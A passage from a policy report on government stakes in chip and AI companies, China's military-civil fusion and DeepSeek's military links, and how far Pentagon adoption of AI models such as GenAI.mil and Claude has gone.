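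Fortune (2026) found no single list of the government's shareholdings, though the government could publish one. Each agency handles its own deals. Intel has to report its agreements to investors because its shares are publicly traded. Private companies, such as the magnet maker Vulcan Elements, make no such filings, so the public depends on what the agency or the company chooses to announce.

### The OpenAI and Nvidia proposals

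| | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in AI developers | Trump said in June 2026 that the public could become "a partner with the companies"; OpenAI had published a plan for a Public Wealth Fund | White House officials had discussed the idea with OpenAI's Sam Altman for over a year; Altman suggested 5 percent from each leading company |
| Shares in Nvidia | Trump said in November 2026 that he had considered it and that it was "probably not too late" | Trump has raised it privately, and officials say he is serious; he has not raised it with Nvidia |

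Deutscher's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026) cites a CNBC report that OpenAI would donate its shares. Returns from an investment fund would then go to the public. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026) attributes the 5 percent figure to a July Financial Times report. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) found that no details of the White House discussions were public as of July.

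If every leading developer gave the same share, the government would have little financial reason to favour OpenAI over Google, but it would have reason to favour all of them over a newcomer that had given nothing. It would also lose money whenever officials delayed a profitable model. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take 50 percent. Trump said his and Sanders's economics "aren't that far apart", but half the shares with full voting rights would give the government a great deal of say in how a company trains its models, while a 5 percent holding without votes would give it none.

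Trump's interest in Nvidia became public during a dispute over who would run the company. Jensen Huang stepped down as chief executive on 12 November over a relationship with a technology executive whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang has said he did not believe she was an intelligence asset. Trump lobbied for his return, and the board reinstated him on 23 November, reportedly after senior officials assured it that he posed no security risk. Trump said on television that day that he "felt very strongly about it". The next day, he said it was "probably not too late" for a stake, according to Mint (2026).

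It is unclear how the government would acquire shares in Nvidia. The government had unpaid grants to Intel that it could convert into shares, but it has given Nvidia nothing equivalent, and Nvidia does not need the money. Primack thinks Trump now has a different kind of leverage, over Huang personally and over a board that has already given way once. Officials could also offer Nvidia easier export licences, though that would amount to trading a security decision for shares.

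### Owner, regulator, customer and licensor

The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares. It also decides which chips Intel's competitors Nvidia and AMD may export, and it took Fable 5 off the market in June. The government pays Intel for secure chips as well. These roles can conflict, because an owner wants a company to charge high prices, a customer wants low prices, and an export licensor sometimes has to forbid the company's most profitable sale.

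Tad DeHaven, a Cato analyst, told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee and now has "a personal stake in the teams". The Intel board papers partly support his worry, because they mention ways the administration could help Intel, "including with customers". Soon after the deal, Nvidia agreed to a $5 billion partnership with Intel. There is no public evidence that officials arranged it, but companies that depend on Commerce for export licences may help Intel without being asked.

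The chip duty creates a milder conflict. Even $600 million a quarter is very little to the US Treasury, so the money probably wouldn't change a licensing decision. A large stake in Nvidia might, because refusing a licence could wipe billions off the value of the government's own shares. Officials would also know about the refusal before other investors did, and Trump told CNBC that he worried about insider-trading accusations.

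The President also has money of his own at stake. CBS News reports that his financial disclosures show tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia shares. Fortune found that accounts in his name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's stake had sent the price up. Nobody has alleged insider trading. The White House says that outside institutions manage the investments independently and that his assets are in a trust run by his children. The children therefore help manage a fortune whose value depends partly on their father's decisions. Section 208, the main conflict-of-interest law, does not apply to the President.

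### Return and supply against favouritism and law

Supporters can point to a large paper profit. The government paid or promised $8.9 billion for Intel shares worth $36 billion by April, whereas an ordinary grant would have returned much less. If taxpayers carry the risk of rescuing a company, it seems fair that they share in its recovery. However, this is one successful stock, and the profit is weak evidence of how many chips Intel makes. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, points out that Intel was the worst-performing technology stock of 2024. If the stock had kept falling, the government would have been under pressure to put in more money to protect what it had already spent.

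The argument that government shares help secure the chip supply starts from a real weakness, since the United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, argues that the government's stake in Intel makes it harder for the company to retreat from manufacturing and attracts private money. The first claim is stronger because the warrant penalizes such a retreat, though the government could have put a similar penalty in a grant agreement without owning shares. For the second claim, the institute cites Nvidia's partnership and a $2 billion investment by SoftBank, but SoftBank announced its investment four days before the government announced its own.

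The legal basis for these deals is weak. When the government took stakes in banks during the 2008 financial crisis, Congress had passed a law for that purpose. Fortune reports that only one of the agencies now making deals, the Development Finance Corporation (the government's development bank), has clear authority to buy shares. Intel warned its investors that a court or Congress could find its deal unauthorised and void. A Republican bill would authorise the practice. Without a statute, no general rule sets when the government must sell its shares or separates the officials who manage them from those who grant licences.

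Congress has so far had trouble getting answers about the government's stakes. In 2026, some Democrats asked for documents on the MP Materials deal, the Lithium Americas deal and others. Lutnick agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee, withdrew, and agreed again after the committee's Republican chairman threatened to subpoena him. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and DeHaven expects them to investigate the stakes.

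## China's military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military technology development. The Chinese state has more ways to influence a private company than the US government has, but there is less public evidence that it has put its frontier AI developers to military work than the policy's name suggests. American politicians often cite the policy as proof that Chinese AI companies work for the state.

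### How the policy developed

The policy began in 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms companies to make civilian goods to help the economy and become more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced the term "military-civil fusion" in 2007. Under Xi Jinping the goal became nearly the opposite of Deng's, an "integrated national strategic system" in which the military can draw on civilian companies and universities. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, trace this history for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

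In January 2017 the Communist Party created a central commission, chaired by Xi, to coordinate military-civil fusion. That July the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan that called for AI technology to move in both directions between civilian and military organisations. The Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs, controls military procurement. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the Seven Sons of National Defense, seven universities with close ties to the arms industry.

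Chinese officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public. McFaul and colleagues don't know why, but they think the government's goals for the defence sector haven't changed.

### How the state reaches companies and universities

The military has published many of its unclassified tenders online since 2015, so companies outside the arms industry can find them. A company that does well on a small public contract may be invited to bid for secret ones, and registered suppliers can receive subsidies.

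State investment funds buy shares in AI companies, often indirectly. *Built and Owned* (2026), a report by the corporate data seller WireScreen, traces 18.1 percent of the Beijing company of the developer Moonshot AI to 18 government bodies, none of which is listed as a direct shareholder. The largest of these stakes, 7.4 percent, belongs to the national pension fund, which may simply want a good return.

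The party's rules also require a party organisation in any company where three or more members work, and company law obliges firms to accommodate it. In state-owned companies the party committee helps make major decisions, but its influence in private ones varies and is hard to observe. According to WireScreen, only seven of the 52 leading figures in Chinese AI on a February 2025 list were party members. Most of the seven were officials or laboratory directors, and one was a chief executive.

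Several laws oblige companies to help the state. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law". The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data. Neither law clearly obliges a company to build a military system in peacetime. The state gains wider powers to requisition civilian resources once it declares a defence mobilisation.

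### What the procurement notices show

The best public data on who supplies AI to the Chinese military comes from McFaul and colleagues, who collected 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the military published between January 2023 and December 2024. Their broad definition of "AI-related" includes drones, simulators and data systems as well as language models. Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract, and the researchers looked closely at the 338 that won two or more.

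| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts won | Recorded value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The figure of 410 is an estimate from the study's totals and averages. On these numbers, nontraditional vendors won almost half the contracts but received only about a quarter of the recorded money, while state-owned companies received 63 percent.

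A nontraditional vendor in this study is any company that doesn't describe itself as state-owned, so some probably have state ties. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts. Until 2021, it was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company involved in government surveillance in Xinjiang. iFlytek executives still owned part of it after the separation.

Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, comes closer to what the policy's designers wanted. A former designer of state-built fighter aircraft founded it in 2016, and two regional governments invested. It then sold its TB-001 combat drone to the military, in one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapons system.

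Among research institutions, the Seven Sons and the Chinese Academy of Sciences won nearly half the contracts. Universities known mainly for civilian work also won contracts. Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones.

The three types of supplier each won slightly more than 60 percent of their recorded bids. McFaul and colleagues take this as a sign of real competition, but it is weak evidence because they calculated the rates only for organisations that had won at least twice, which leaves out companies that bid repeatedly and failed. The notices also list only the three most competitive bids.

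The notices have other limits:

- They leave out classified purchases, which may include the most important ones.
- Only 2,090 of them give a price. Those add up to $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of Chinese military spending.
- They show who won a contract, but not whether the product worked or whether anyone used it.
- Some notices from early 2023 are missing. Between May and December the number rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of about 20 percent. (The study says 16 percent, which doesn't fit its own counts.)

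The data also ends just before January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, the model that made Chinese frontier AI famous. It can't show whether the military has since turned to frontier developers.

*China's Military AI Wish List*, a companion study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul published in February 2026, examined thousands of requests for proposals from the same two years. The military wanted AI to support commanders' decisions, improve sensors and combine data from different sources. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, many requests set short deadlines that allow cheap, quick trials. This approach should suit small companies with a product they can adapt. It resembles the Pentagon's use of prototype agreements for commercial AI.

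### DeepSeek and the military

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes China's leaders as "seemingly surprised" by the success of DeepSeek's R1 model, so they probably had not planned it. The leaders then invited leading AI developers to high-level party meetings.

The most specific evidence of military interest comes from procurement records in a November 2026 report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a notice of 10 July that specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a network where personnel practise attacking and defending computers. The model was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In January the military had sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen,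 Alibaba's model. These records show what the military wanted to buy, but the committees did not identify a live operation that used DeepSeek.

The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the Chinese military had "very likely" built intelligence tools with models from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, as well as models from Meta and OpenAI.

In June 2025 a senior US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations (Taipei Times, 2025). The official said this support went beyond making models openly available and included technology services for military research institutions. The official also said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of China's military and defence industry, and that it shared user information with China's surveillance apparatus.

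The official spoke anonymously, and Reuters could not verify the procurement data. A mention in a procurement record may mean only that a buyer wants a server able to run the model. The claim about technology services, if true, would be much better evidence of cooperation, but the US government does not seem to have published proof.

DeepSeek has said little in public. It did not answer Reuters' questions about privacy or its chip supply. The Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* notes DeepSeek's claim that it did not train its models on illegally imported chips. The company's silence about the military is hard to interpret, because a Chinese company that publicly denied helping its own armed forces might get into trouble at home.

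On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's products, and other companies' tools built with them, from civilian agencies. The Straits Times' *China opposes ban on use of DeepSeek by US government agencies* reports that the department acted because DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the government has "extensive authority" to access company infrastructure. Beijing replied that Washington had "overstretched" the idea of national security. The department's reasoning is strong for DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' questions to those servers. It is weaker for a copy of the model that an American company runs on its own computers, though that copy could still have hidden flaws.

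### What open weights can prove

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a military unit can download a model and run it without asking or telling the company. Finding a DeepSeek model in a military system is therefore not evidence that the company cooperated. Better evidence would be a support contract, company engineers at a military site, or a version the company had trained on military data.

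A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). That doesn't mean either company agreed to help. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, complained that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical support for a model that the Chinese military later used. Nvidia's stated purpose was to improve its own products and attract developers to them, according to the committee's press release *Moolenaar* (2026).

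A company that publishes a model's weights also gives up control over how the model is used. The licence for some of DeepSeek's earlier models prohibited military use, but R1 came with a standard open-source licence without that limit. Even the older licence would have been almost impossible to enforce, because DeepSeek cannot see what happens to a downloaded copy. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts either, but it knew that the Pentagon was a customer.

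The evidence of direct contact is somewhat stronger for Zhipu, another leading developer. The House committees reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

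### Do Chinese companies simply do what the state asks?

Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, argues that American companies may refuse defence work, whereas Chinese companies are unlikely to refuse and legally cannot. The Office of Senator Rick Scott goes further, claiming that when the Communist Party's demands conflict with US law, Chinese companies must advance the party's goals whatever the effect on their profits. These arguments are about what the state could demand, and are less informative about how often it makes such demands of AI developers or how well the companies carry them out.

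The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay, argues that Beijing prefers steering companies to owning them. China's frontier developers need talented engineers, paying customers and room to experiment, and a takeover could drive away the people who made the companies useful. The essay also finds no evidence that these developers, unlike American ones, have been deeply involved in military work. The House committees' later findings weaken this claim slightly, mainly because of the visits to Zhipu.

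The old suppliers still have an advantage, according to the procurement data. Twenty-five organisations won 23 percent of the contracts, and state-owned companies remain protected from competition for most major weapons. Only five of the 331 suppliers whose headquarters the researchers could locate were in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province and an important centre of AI. The military was apparently buying much of its AI from places where it already had suppliers.

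China's construction of AI data centres also shows signs of duplicated effort. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a report by a company that sells intelligence on such risks, cites a Chinese government-affiliated research institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres built or announced in China by mid-2024. Strider itself identified projected computing capacity of over seven times the national target for 2025. Some of the centres may never open, but the total suggests many local projects more than one coordinated plan. Strider found that at least 88 of the 856 organisations involved had ties to the military, the defence industry or bodies under US sanctions, but it documented no such ties for the rest.

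The companies also compete with each other. Tencent has invested in all five leading independent developers while building its own frontier models. If the state were assigning the work, it probably wouldn't divide it this way.

The Chinese state clearly does set directions for AI development. The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report with the Select Committee on China (2026) quotes a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It adds that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading developers sustain heavy losses. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) found that most Chinese laboratories now publish their code and weights. Government policy encourages this, but publishing also wins users for the companies, so it is hard to know how many would do it without that encouragement.

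The same uncertainty affects an accusation about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In September 2026 three US agencies alleged that DeepSeek and five other Chinese developers had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models. They said the Chinese government was "likely" aware, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Even if the government knew, that would not show it ordered the extraction, since a company that wants to catch up with its American rivals will often do what the state wants without instructions.

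A better test would be a conflict between the state's interests and a company's plans, and one may be coming. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, while Liang promised investors at least once that DeepSeek would keep developing open-source models, according to Fortune (2026).

### Chinese and American leverage compared

| Lever | China | United States |
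|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to help | General duty to support intelligence work | Orders under particular statutes, which companies can often challenge in court |
| Shares in frontier developers | Stakes in several, often held through funds | None publicly known |
| Release of models | Developers register many public-facing services with regulators | Voluntary review, though Commerce used export controls against Fable 5 |
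| Military purchases | Thousands of mostly small public contracts, plus secret ones | Announced agreements with eight companies for classified networks |
| Open refusal | No well-documented case among frontier developers | Anthropic refused, lost its contracts and sued |

The size of a state's shareholding is a poor guide to its influence. DeepSeek raised more than $7.4 billion in its first funding round in June 2026 (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026, *DeepSeek Closes Record $7 Billion-Plus Funding with Unusual Deal Structure*). The commercial investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, and they cannot sell for five years. According to Capacity, the exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which bought its shares directly, kept its voting rights and may sell at any time.

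WireScreen puts the fund's stake at 0.28 percent and Liang's at 81.6 percent, so the fund cannot outvote him. Its vote may matter more as a sign that the state expects its views to be heard. The US government owns far more of Intel, about a tenth, but it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

American developers may already be more involved in their government's security work than Chinese developers are in theirs. According to an essay in the Cairo Review, Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. No comparable posting is publicly known for DeepSeek. This difference may partly reflect how much each country reveals, because American contracts sometimes come out through lawsuits, leaks and congressional letters, and China has few equivalents.

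### Who answers to whom

China has answers to some of the four questions about accountability. The party leadership and the Central Military Commission decide what the military should develop, and individual units choose many of the products. Regulators learn about models that companies offer to the public. Military auditors and party disciplinary inspectors can examine contracts, and the military can ban suppliers that break its bidding rules.

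Senior procurement officials can face severe punishment too. In July 2023 the military's Equipment Development Department asked the public for information about corruption in procurement going back to 2017. Li Shangfu, who had run the department for most of that time, lost his post as defence minister three months later, and the party expelled him for corruption in 2024. His case is not evidence that anyone would be punished for using AI to watch the wrong people or choose the wrong target.

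Outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek knows how the military uses its models, whether the company could decline a military request for help, or who tests a model before a commander relies on it. No independent auditor or opposition party can demand answers. Chinese citizens can sue government agencies over many decisions, but the law bars suits over acts of state in national defence.

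## How far and how fast integration has gone

American AI developers seem to work more closely with their government than Chinese developers do with theirs, but that comparison does not show whether integration in the United States has sped up. Four rough measures are available: the money agencies commit, the number of officials who use the systems, companies' access to classified networks, and how hard it is for the government to do without a supplier. These measures can diverge, since an agency can pay almost nothing for a model its staff use all day.

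### Ceilings and obligations

Contract announcements usually give a ceiling, the most the government could pay. An obligation is the sum an agency has legally committed, so it is a better guide to spending. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) totals ceilings and obligations for federal contracts whose descriptions contain "artificial intelligence" or "AI". It covers three periods of different lengths, so the table also gives obligations per year.

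| Contracts starting | New contracts | Obligated | Obligated per year | Potential value | Obligated share of potential value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | $261 million | about $50 million | $355 million | 74% |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | $675 million | about $405 million | $4.6 billion | 15% |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | about $2.9 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% |

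Between the midpoints of these periods, the yearly sum grew about 1.8-fold a year at first and about 2.6-fold a year later. By this count, spending accelerated. The Pentagon accounts for 98.9 percent of the latest potential value, so these figures almost entirely reflect defence.

Potential value grew much faster than obligations, so quoting only the $91.8 billion greatly overstates what the government has spent. Part of the gap reflects timing, because an agency that has just signed a five-year contract will not have committed most of the money yet. But some ceilings do little more than allow the government to buy. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the Pentagon's four prototype awards would reach their full value only if the department exercised every option. Their ceilings total $800 million, while the visible commitments total about $8 million.

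The totals are also uncertain because Denford and colleagues searched for words in contract descriptions, a method that misses contracts officials describe in other terms. Fortune (2024) found that the Pentagon's records did not label Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System, worth up to $480 million, as AI. (The Pentagon had ordered only $70 million of work under it.) The method can also exaggerate growth, because officials and contractors now have more reason to put "AI" in the description of software they would have bought anyway. The published figures do not fully agree, either. They give the Pentagon 657 contracts in 2024 but all agencies together only 489, perhaps because one number is cumulative. The count also covers every kind of AI, so it does not show how much went to frontier developers.

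Other transaction agreements, the form the Pentagon used for its prototype awards, create a further gap. Poulson, in a Substack post about OpenAI's work for US Cyber Command, writes that these agreements are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending site. Some appear in commercial databases such as HigherGov, which lists the Cyber Command agreement, signed in October 2025 for "AI platform training", at $3.5 million, all of it obligated. That is more than the publicly visible commitment under OpenAI's better-known $200 million award.

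Federal spending figures also miss a good deal of AI use because prices are so low. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other agencies, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, and xAI then offered Grok for $0.42 per agency. At those prices, an agency could give every employee access to a model without any visible change in federal spending. The companies presumably expect to charge more once staff are used to the models.

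### What the government is worth to the companies

A $200 million award over two years averages at most $100 million a year, or 0.25 percent of revenue for a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue.

The comparison can be more exact for Anthropic, which filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026 for a stock-market listing. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports revenue of $4.59 billion for 2025 and $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter. A payment of $100 million a year would have been 2.2 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, the year it signed its prototype agreement, and 0.15 percent of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

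Anthropic's defence business was larger than its prototype agreement. In March its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Defense Department work alone were at risk, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Anthropic was trying to show serious harm, so it had reason to choose a high estimate. Even $900 million would be less than 3 percent of what the company took in during the first nine months of 2026.

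The prospectus sets a looser upper limit on direct sales, since no single customer provided more than 10 percent of revenue in those nine months. If a contractor such as Palantir buys Claude and builds it into a product for the Pentagon, Anthropic may record the contractor, not the Pentagon, as the customer.

On these numbers, the federal government is a small customer for Anthropic, and probably a less important one than a year earlier. For smaller developers, though, a defence contract could be a large part of sales.

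### Two million users

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The portal had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million by mid-June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). It had almost 1.7 million at the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). By late September, more than 2 million people had used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That was roughly two thirds of the about 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors who have access.

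That is very fast adoption for a government computer system. However, the reports count different things. Constantin calls the 1.5 million "daily users", while Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, describes the same number as workers who use the portal. The growth between June and September was larger than it looks if the June figure covered everyone who had ever logged in and the September figure covered one week, but smaller if the June figure was daily.

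None of these figures measures how much work people do with the portal. Someone who asks one question counts the same as someone who drafts with it all week. In practice, some staff also have to use AI whether or not it helps them. One official told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that staff may not bring work to the official's office unless they have run it through AI at least once.

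Another official told Vincent that the portal could not connect to an email inbox, offered no API (a way for other software to call the model), and did not let the official build agents. With a private Claude subscription at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI task force, said that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Hetrick's job is to promote such tools, and he presumably picked a good example. Both accounts can be true, because a specialist team can build things that an ordinary user cannot.

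GenAI.mil also handles only unclassified work. A person familiar with OpenAI's side of the project gave Vincent the example of filling out travel forms. A few hundred intelligence analysts who depend on a model to sort drone footage would matter more for national security than a million people who use one for travel claims. The portal's user numbers would not include those analysts.

One unclassified use of AI affects oversight because Pentagon officials have used GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress, which relies on such reports to check the Pentagon.

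### From 18 months to under three

The Pentagon has reportedly cut the time it takes to approve AI companies for classified networks from 18 months or more to under three months. A large drop is plausible, since Anthropic waited 18 months for its Top Secret facility clearance and the Pentagon later announced classified agreements with eight companies within a few months.

The two figures may not measure the same process, though. A facility clearance covers a company, including its owners, premises and staff, while system approval covers software on a particular network. A model that runs on a cloud the Pentagon has already approved can reuse much of the earlier security work, and officials who have admitted one language model know more about how to admit another, so later companies would have got through faster even if nobody had changed the rules. Start and end dates for each approval would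 settle the matter, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published them.

An approved model is also not necessarily in use. More than three months after OpenAI's classified agreement, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Officials were working during a war and against a deadline they had set themselves. Some of the speed may therefore have come from a rush to replace one supplier, and approvals could slow down again.

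A shorter process could mean less duplicated paperwork or less checking, and the Pentagon's staffing is a reason to worry about the checking. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) describes a report by the congressional auditor on the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI. The office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were unfinished in April. A council meant to share advice between military organisations did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four of those organisations said more collaboration could have helped with problems they met during that time. The office's vacancies suggest that the Pentagon added models faster than it added people to work out how to use them responsibly. They are not evidence that the security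 approvals were careless, because the office does not appear to run those approvals.

### Taking Claude out

The best evidence of dependence on a supplier is what happens when that supplier is gone. Hegseth's decision to expel Anthropic over its limits on how its AI could be used was close to a natural experiment, in which events outside a researcher's control remove one factor and the rest adjusts.

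- **27 February 2026.** Hegseth gave the department six months to phase out Anthropic's products.
- **8 June.** Tech Times reported that the Pentagon was still testing replacements.
- **10 September.** Emil Michael said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, and that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago".
- **5 October.** The department stated that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

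The removal took 220 days, more than five weeks beyond the six-month deadline. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a repost of a BBC report, found no clear reason for the delay. Several people familiar with the work told the BBC that Claude was still in use a week before the announcement, including through Maven and in operations against Iran.

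Their account conflicts with Michael's. Palantir may have switched the main system while some units kept an older arrangement, or one side may have been wrong. Michael had argued for excluding Anthropic, so he had a reason to make the change sound easy. The BBC's sources were mostly anonymous and included contractors who may have preferred the old tool. But the department made its statement only after the BBC had asked about continued use, which makes the sources more credible.

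One source said Pentagon employees had used Claude, including the Mythos models, throughout the dispute. Mythos came out after their leaders had ordered them to remove Anthropic's older products, so if the source is right, some employees started using a new Anthropic product after that order.

Claude was hard to remove because it was part of Maven, a larger system that Palantir runs. Analysts use Maven to find and organise satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. Claude and other models then processed that material for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Replacing Claude meant changing the software around it and testing the results. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that the delay shows such models are "not just plug and play".

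OpenAI's and xAI's models took over at least part of the work. Michael said users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster. The BBC's sources described Claude as a critical tool for sorting large amounts of information, and a former senior official recalled concern about moving to OpenAI. Neither side gave error rates or the time a task took before and after the change. Newer models from any company might well beat an older Claude, so users' preferences don't show whether the Pentagon would have been better off upgrading to a newer Claude.

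The delay is also a rough measure. Officials may have moved slowly because a war began the day after Hegseth's order, or because they expected a settlement or a court ruling that would let them keep Claude. The department made its statement ten days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion.

Michael conceded that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake whatever one thought of Anthropic. The Pentagon now has several suppliers, so it probably depends less on any one developer, but its dependence on frontier developers as a group has not fallen, since the known replacements are other companies' models. There are no reports of a unit going back to working without a model. Palantir remained the intermediary between the Pentagon and model developers throughout.

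### Is this more than the industry's own growth?

The terms remain voluntary. Developers can decline government testing, and the Pentagon announced some of its classified agreements before it had formal contracts. Announcements are therefore weak evidence of integration. The user numbers are much stronger evidence, because 2 million people were using the portal whatever the legal terms.

Anthropic's expulsion is also a clear case of integration going backwards. But the Pentagon responded by bringing in Anthropic's rivals, and the expulsion never covered the whole government. By early October relations were improving, and President Trump had met Dario Amodei twice in a week.

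A harder objection is that the government may be buying more AI simply because everyone is. Denford and colleagues cite a projection that worldwide AI spending would rise 44 percent in 2026. Federal obligations grew much faster, about 2.6-fold a year. Anthropic's revenue grew faster still, and was 14 times as high in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025. Government spending has therefore outpaced the broad AI market while probably shrinking as a share of Anthropic's sales.

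The industry's growth does not make the government less reliant on the companies, because an agency that adopts AI at the same pace as a bank still ends up relying on it. Industry growth does matter for the government's influence as a buyer, which depends on its share of revenue, and that share seems to be falling. Denford and colleagues think the government is still experimenting, partly because 87 percent of the firms in their data hold only one or two contracts.

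The evidence of acceleration is therefore strongest for use. GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 users to 2 million in under ten months, although it is unknown how extensively they use it. Obligated money also rose at an increasing rate, but by much less than the contract ceilings suggest. More companies have agreements for classified networks than a year ago, but the reported fall in approval times cannot be checked without dates for individual approvals.

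Dependence is the hardest trend to measure. In the Claude case, replacing one supplier took more than seven months, but there is no earlier removal to compare this with. The Pentagon could get a second measurement without another dispute by switching off one model for a week in an exercise and recording which work stopped.

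## Who answers for what under each arrangement

The Pentagon took more than seven months to replace Claude. A customer that needs that long to switch can't easily threaten to leave, and that threat is the main sanction most government buyers of AI have in their contracts. Other sanctions come from general law, which American judges and legislators mostly developed with simpler products and services in mind.

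| Arrangement | Who decides | Who is told | Who can check | Who can impose a consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon prototype and classified agreements | Company designs the model; Pentagon chooses the uses | Pentagon; Congress sometimes | Pentagon testers, inspector general, congressional auditor | Pentagon, by ending the agreement; Congress, through the budget |
| A company's own limits on use | Company writes the limit; Pentagon applies it | Officials who run the system | Inspector general, cleared committees | Company can sue or withdraw; Pentagon can exclude the company |
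| Testing before release | Developer; NSA director decides which models are covered | Government testers | CAISI, NSA, UK AISI | Nobody under the agreements; Commerce under export law |
| White House accord | Company | Company's board | Auditor the company hires | Nobody under the accord; FTC under consumer law |
| Genesis Mission | Energy Secretary sets goals; laboratories and companies do the work | President, once a year | Inspector general, congressional auditor | Energy Department, through fees and contracts |
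| Part-time officials | Their agency | Ethics officers, often in confidence | Ethics officers, inspector general | Prosecutors; the Army for reservists |
| Government shares | Company management | Investors, if the company is listed | Congress, auditors, courts | Other shareholders; officials, mainly through their other powers |
| China's military-civil fusion | Party and military leaders; units choose products | Party and military | Military auditors, party inspectors | Party and military |

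The parties mostly inform each other. No arrangement gives people a general right to be told when a government uses a model on them. Some of the strongest sanctions come from outside the arrangement, as when the Commerce Department used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market.

### What the public and Congress can learn

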